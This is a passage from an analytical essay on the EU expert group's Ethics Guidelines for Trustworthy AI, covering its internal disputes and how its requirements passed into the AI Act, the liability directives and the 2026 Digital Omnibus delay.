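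According to Metzinger, the industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" stayed in the document, and Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure of that. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment when Klöver and Fanta asked her, so their article relies on the people who lost the argument. Industry was not united, since Bergmann worked for a company.

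The final text still lists critical concerns, including covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. It also has a general rule that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests. Metzinger acknowledged the general rule on his slides but did not think it made up for the loss of the red lines. A red line would have ruled out a citizen-scoring system in advance, while the general rule lets the developer decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

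The group also fought over whether to include long-term risks. In the draft, it had named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself without supervision. It thought these unlikely, but potentially so harmful that they deserved research. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave if the passage stayed in. The group kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns and moved the scenarios to a footnote, where it noted that many considered them unrealistic.

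Industry was not solely responsible for that cut. Smuha recalls that members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting, and that their opinions often did not depend on whether they came from companies, academia or civil society. Most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether these scenarios counted as such risks.

### The charge of ethics washing

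In a newspaper article in April 2019, Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also called them the best in the world on the subject. Extracts of the article appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

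These judgements are compatible because Metzinger thought the United States and China had nothing comparable, which made the standard for comparison low. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes another passage of the article, in which he praised the guidelines' basis in European fundamental values and found the abstract principles at least acceptable. However, he thought the guidelines lacked substance on concrete applications and long-term risks. Haggstrom, who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

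Metzinger also rejected the concept of "trustworthy AI". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that a reliable machine makes an untrustworthy company's bad behaviour more effective. Commenters on the draft had raised a similar objection, and the group replied in the final text that the term included the people and organisations behind a system. This answers the objection to the wording, but a voluntary text has little effect on a company that does not intend to behave well.

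Pachl's criticism was more practical. She called the voluntary guidelines "far too little" and asked who would be liable when several companies contributed to a harmful product, and how people could challenge automated decisions. The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, supported the guidelines' aims in *Laying down the law on AI* but considered the guidelines only a first step.

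Bonefeld-Dahl saw the same process as a success, and in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she called the result a breakthrough because people from such different backgrounds had produced it. She also defended the pilot, arguing that policymakers could avoid unforeseen consequences only by trying out the assessment list in real life. That is a good argument for testing a questionnaire but a weaker one for delaying rules on practices such as covert AI, where the objection is to the practice itself, not to how well a checklist works.

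Smuha thought critics of the voluntary format were wrong to blame the expert group, because expert groups cannot make law and the Commission had explicitly asked this one for non-binding guidelines. She argued that ethics and law were both necessary and that neither could replace the other. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was reviewing several of them, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. Her argument shows that the group did not choose ethics over law, but leaves open whether the Commission should have asked for ethics first.

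### What the group recommended on law

The group's second task is a better test of the charge. On 26 June 2019 it published 33 recommendations on policy and investment, many of which had little to do with regulation. IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* mentions retraining to reduce inequality, safeguards against biased data and a "clean data slate" for children when they reach adulthood.

The group wanted AI governance based on risk, starting with a survey of the EU laws that already applied, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. Smuha adds that it called on the EU to explore binding regulation for the "critical concerns" in the guidelines, the section where Metzinger's red lines had ended up. For systems that could significantly affect human lives, the group proposed considering three legal duties that would have turned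 parts of the voluntary guidelines into law: keeping records that make decisions traceable, allowing audits, and submitting to oversight before use.

The wording was cautious, since "explore" and "consider" don't commit anyone to act. Even so, a group trying to replace law with ethics is unlikely to have suggested making its own ethical requirements compulsory. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations but disagreed about the need for stricter laws, so the text was not simply the work of industry's critics.

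Metzinger's definition also covered delay, and the critics had some evidence of that. The group had suspended its discussions on law in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta thought this suited Digitaleurope and its members. But the interruption delayed the group's recommendations by a few weeks at most, since its December draft had promised them for May 2019 in one place and mid-2019 in another. It is harder to know whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without the guidelines, because its 2018 strategy had not planned one.

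## How did voluntary guidelines lead to the AI Act?

Much of the Ethics Guidelines became law in 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act. The Act's main technical requirements are based on the guidelines, but the decision to legislate came largely from Ursula von der Leyen, who promised an AI law before she became Commission president. The Act made the requirements enforceable but narrower, and in 2026 the EU postponed them before any company had to meet them.

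### From guidelines to proposal

The European Commission endorsed the seven requirements in April 2019 without announcing a law. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it planned only to review the results of the pilot in early 2020 and "propose any next steps". But it also endorsed the group's view that supervision should depend on the possible harm, an idea that later became the basis of the AI Act.

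In July 2019, as the nominee for Commission president, von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. The pilot did not end until 1 December, the day she took office, so she had committed the Commission to proposing a law before it knew how well the voluntary approach worked.

Within the 100 days, the Commission produced a consultation document, the White Paper of 19 February 2020, rather than a bill. The White Paper replaced the three pillars with an "ecosystem of excellence", which covered research, investment and uptake, and an "ecosystem of trust", which covered regulation. The socio-economic pillar was no longer separate, and skills moved into the excellence part, mainly as a way to supply AI specialists and help companies adopt the technology. The trust part addressed some concerns about workers by proposing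 to treat recruitment software as high-risk in every case. Job losses and social protection, which the Commission had discussed in 2018, received little attention.

The Commission used the guidelines to find gaps in the law. It concluded that existing legislation reflected several of the seven requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. It proposed binding rules for high-risk uses only. An application would normally count as high-risk if both the sector and the use were risky. Health care was a risky sector, for example, but a hospital's appointment system would not usually count as high-risk.

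Two members of the expert group, Thomas Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had purged the White Paper of any substantive ethical position. They said it had ignored autonomous weapons and the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. They called the group's few ethicists "nothing but a fig leaf" and complained that the Commission had published the paper without waiting for the group's final results, leaving members to learn of it from the press.

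Their complaint is stronger on process than on content. The Commission's proposed duties on data, record-keeping, information, robustness and human oversight all had close counterparts in the guidelines. The Commission left out the ethical argument behind these duties, along with aims that were hard to turn into a test. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh praised the plan to check high-risk systems before sale, but objected to judging risk by sector because software can easily move from one use to another. The Commission changed course on this point in its proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, which dropped the two-part test and listed specific high-risk uses.

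Parliament and the member states negotiated until December 2023 and adopted the law in spring 2024. Smuha records in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### How the AI Act divides up risk

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, distinguish four levels of risk in the Act:

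- **Unacceptable risk:** Article 5 bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring.
- **High risk:** companies may sell these systems only if they meet set requirements. The category includes AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and uses listed in an annex, including recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- **Limited risk:** Article 50 requires companies to tell people certain things, for example that they are talking to a chatbot.
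- **Minimal risk:** most other systems, such as spam filters, face no comparable duties.

A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can claim an exemption for a system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list if the system poses no significant risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements and then attach the CE mark, the label found on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains that providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. The law therefore kept some of the guidelines' self-assessment but added inspections and fines.

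### What became of the seven requirements?

Articles 9 to 15 contain the Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements follow the guidelines closely on robustness and documentation, but hardly at all on society and the environment.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Main duties for high-risk systems | What the duties leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can understand, override and stop the system | The wider aim of supporting human autonomy |
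| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training and test data | Privacy, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: technical documentation, logs and instructions for the organisation using the system | Openness about the business model behind the system |
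| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in the data | Diverse design teams and public participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None specifically | Almost everything |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12: records that authorities can inspect | Compensation for people harmed |

The legislators acknowledged the guidelines' influence in the AI Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law but do not create duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7*, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes all seven requirements and presents them as non-binding principles and a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

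The Act leaves the sixth requirement mainly to those codes. Article 95, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, encourages codes that cover energy efficiency and other elements of the guidelines. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* shows that legislators also left inclusive design and the diversity of development teams to such codes. The SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls companies' binding environmental obligations "meager".

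The AI Act turned ethical aims from the voluntary guidelines into product-safety rules. With lending software, for example, the guidelines left the bank to judge for itself whether borrowers were treated fairly. Under the Act, the software company has to examine its data for bias, keep logs and design the product so that bank staff can reject a recommendation. The bank has to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and assign trained people to supervise it. The Act doesn't require either of them to consider whether using software in lending decisions benefits society.

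A product rule also needs criteria that a company can test its product against. The Act does not specify how much bias is too much, and leaves such details largely to harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by private European standards organisations. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law.

Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed experts who were writing these standards. She found that the organisations avoided hard choices about values by keeping the standards general, which risked repeating the ethics charters that the standards were supposed to make practical. Large multinationals were also over-represented, while academics and civil society groups struggled to find the time and money to take part. Critics had already accused industry of having too much influence over the guidelines, and the EU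 then left much of the detail to bodies in which large companies had a similar advantage. Gornet proposes separate standards for particular uses, since a fair lending system and a fair medical system may need different tests.

### Who pays for the damage?

The guidelines' accountability requirement included redress for people harmed by AI. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision, but gives them no right to compensation. The Commission dealt with compensation separately, through the review of liability law it had promised in 2018.

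The Commission published its report on safety and liability with the White Paper, about eight months late. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, which went further than the guidance it had promised.

The first, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024 and is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update or the system's continued learning causes after sale, as long as the manufacturer still controls the system. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules address the Commission's worry in 2018 about robots that behave in unforeseen ways.

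However, the directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not the loss of a job opportunity because recruitment software discriminated against an applicant. The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made such cases easier to bring under national law. In some circumstances, it would have allowed courts to presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Rejected applicants still have to rely on equality law, data protection law and national liability rules.

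### What became of the red lines?

Industry members of the expert group had objected to the term "red lines", but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* uses it for the practices that the Act bans. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) identifies four kinds of ban in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Legislators increased the number to eight, adding bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The Act includes partial bans on two of the four subjects for which Metzinger and Bergmann had drafted red lines.

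The AI Act bans social scoring only in some cases. In 2021 the Commission proposed a ban for public authorities alone, but the final ban also covers companies. According to the text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it applies when a score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. For example, a welfare office could not cut someone's benefits because of a score based on their social media posts. A score based on relevant behaviour, with proportionate consequences, remains legal. This is closer to the compromise in the expert group's December 2018 draft than to an absolute prohibition.

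Facial identification has a narrower ban. Police may not use real-time biometric identification in public places except to:

- search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses, and police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover identifying people later from recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk. The exceptions are broad enough that a city could still install the necessary cameras and software, but police could not legally use them to identify everyone who walks past.

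Legislators decided to require disclosure of covert AI rather than ban it. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. For an ordinary chatbot, this achieves most of what a ban would have, since an AI system that identifies itself is no longer covert.

Autonomous weapons fall outside the Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on an international ban. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh suspected that the arms industry had kept the subject out of the White Paper, but they offered no evidence. A simpler explanation for the exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission could still have supported a ban, however.

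### How much did the 2018 strategy cause?

The Act's recitals can be clearly traced back through the White Paper to the strategy's promise of guidelines. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of process "norm diffusion", in which informal norms spread until lawmakers make them binding. On his account, the Commission's 2021 proposal absorbed ethical norms for AI.

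But Burri traces those norms back well before the strategy, to robotics principles drawn up in the United Kingdom in 2010 and to later work by engineers and AI researchers. Many of these lists already included safety, responsibility and transparency, so the Commission could have found similar principles without the expert group. Gornet likewise sees the group as a notable influence on the Act, alongside the GDPR and product-safety law. Product-safety law provided the CE mark, the checks before sale and the reliance on standards, none of which depended on the guidelines.

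The decision to legislate is harder to credit to the strategy. In 2018 the Commission had no plan for an AI law, and Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* found no clear support in the guidelines for specific new regulation. In June 2019, three weeks before von der Leyen's pledge, the expert group did recommend exploring binding rules. That recommendation may have had some influence, but the timing does not prove it.

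Parliament had wanted legislation since 2017, and in October 2020 it sent the Commission a complete draft regulation on the ethics of AI. Von der Leyen had promised to answer such formal requests with a legislative proposal. The Commission also wanted to prevent member states from passing conflicting laws, a concern that dated from the 2018 strategy. The prominence of that concern in the AI Act is weak evidence of motive, because the Act rests mainly on Article 114, the single-market provision that Parliament had suggested in 2017. The EU can use that article only to remove or prevent obstacles to the market, so the Commission would have had to cite the risk of conflicting laws whatever its main reason for acting.

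The 2018 strategy had the least influence on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal did not include these rules, but Wörsdörfer describes how the Council and Parliament both wanted to extend the Act to general-purpose AI during the negotiations. The final rules require all developers of these models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The strategy and the guidelines had concentrated on particular applications, such as medical devices or recruitment tools, so neither offered a ready-made way to regulate a model that might be used for both.

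The strategy therefore did more to shape the requirements for high-risk systems than to bring about the law. An AI law was likely once von der Leyen had promised one, but without the expert group it might have covered human oversight in less detail.

### The Digital Omnibus

Companies have not yet had to comply with Articles 9 to 15. These articles were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

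The legislators' main reason, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Companies would have had to prove that their systems met the requirements without knowing which tests to use, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

Competitiveness was the other reason. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. The companies generally supported the Act's risk-based approach but complained of duplicated paperwork, unclear responsibilities and costs that fell hardest on small firms. Some interviewees described companies avoiding high-risk products altogether. The sample is too small to show how common this was, and the German AI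 Association, an industry body, supported the study. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless recommended clarifying the rules rather than weakening them.

Civil society groups in the same study warned that simplification could erode protection, especially against biometric surveillance. The delay gives them grounds for concern, because a provider that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can generally keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The 16-month postponement gives companies more time to prepare recruitment or lending software, but it also lets more of that software stay on the market under the old rules.

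Legislators made other concessions to industry. They exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must instead add equivalent protections to the machinery safety law by August 2028. They also clarified that AI used only for convenience or to improve performance does not count as a safety component.

At the same time, lawmakers added a ban to Article 5. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits "nudification" apps, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for these purposes, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is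 higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The amendment reverses part of the 2018 argument, although, as the National Law Review points out, it is not a general retreat from regulation. In 2018 the Commission expected rules to create trust, and trust to increase the use of AI. In 2026 legislators described compliance as a burden "heavier than expected" and relaxed several duties, partly to help companies compete. They gave more weight to the investment pillar than to the ethics and law pillar where the rules imposed costs on many ordinary businesses, but they kept and extended the bans. Competition was one cause of the delay. Another was that the EU had chosen to turn ethical aims into product requirements, and the standards organisations had not finished working out how to test them.
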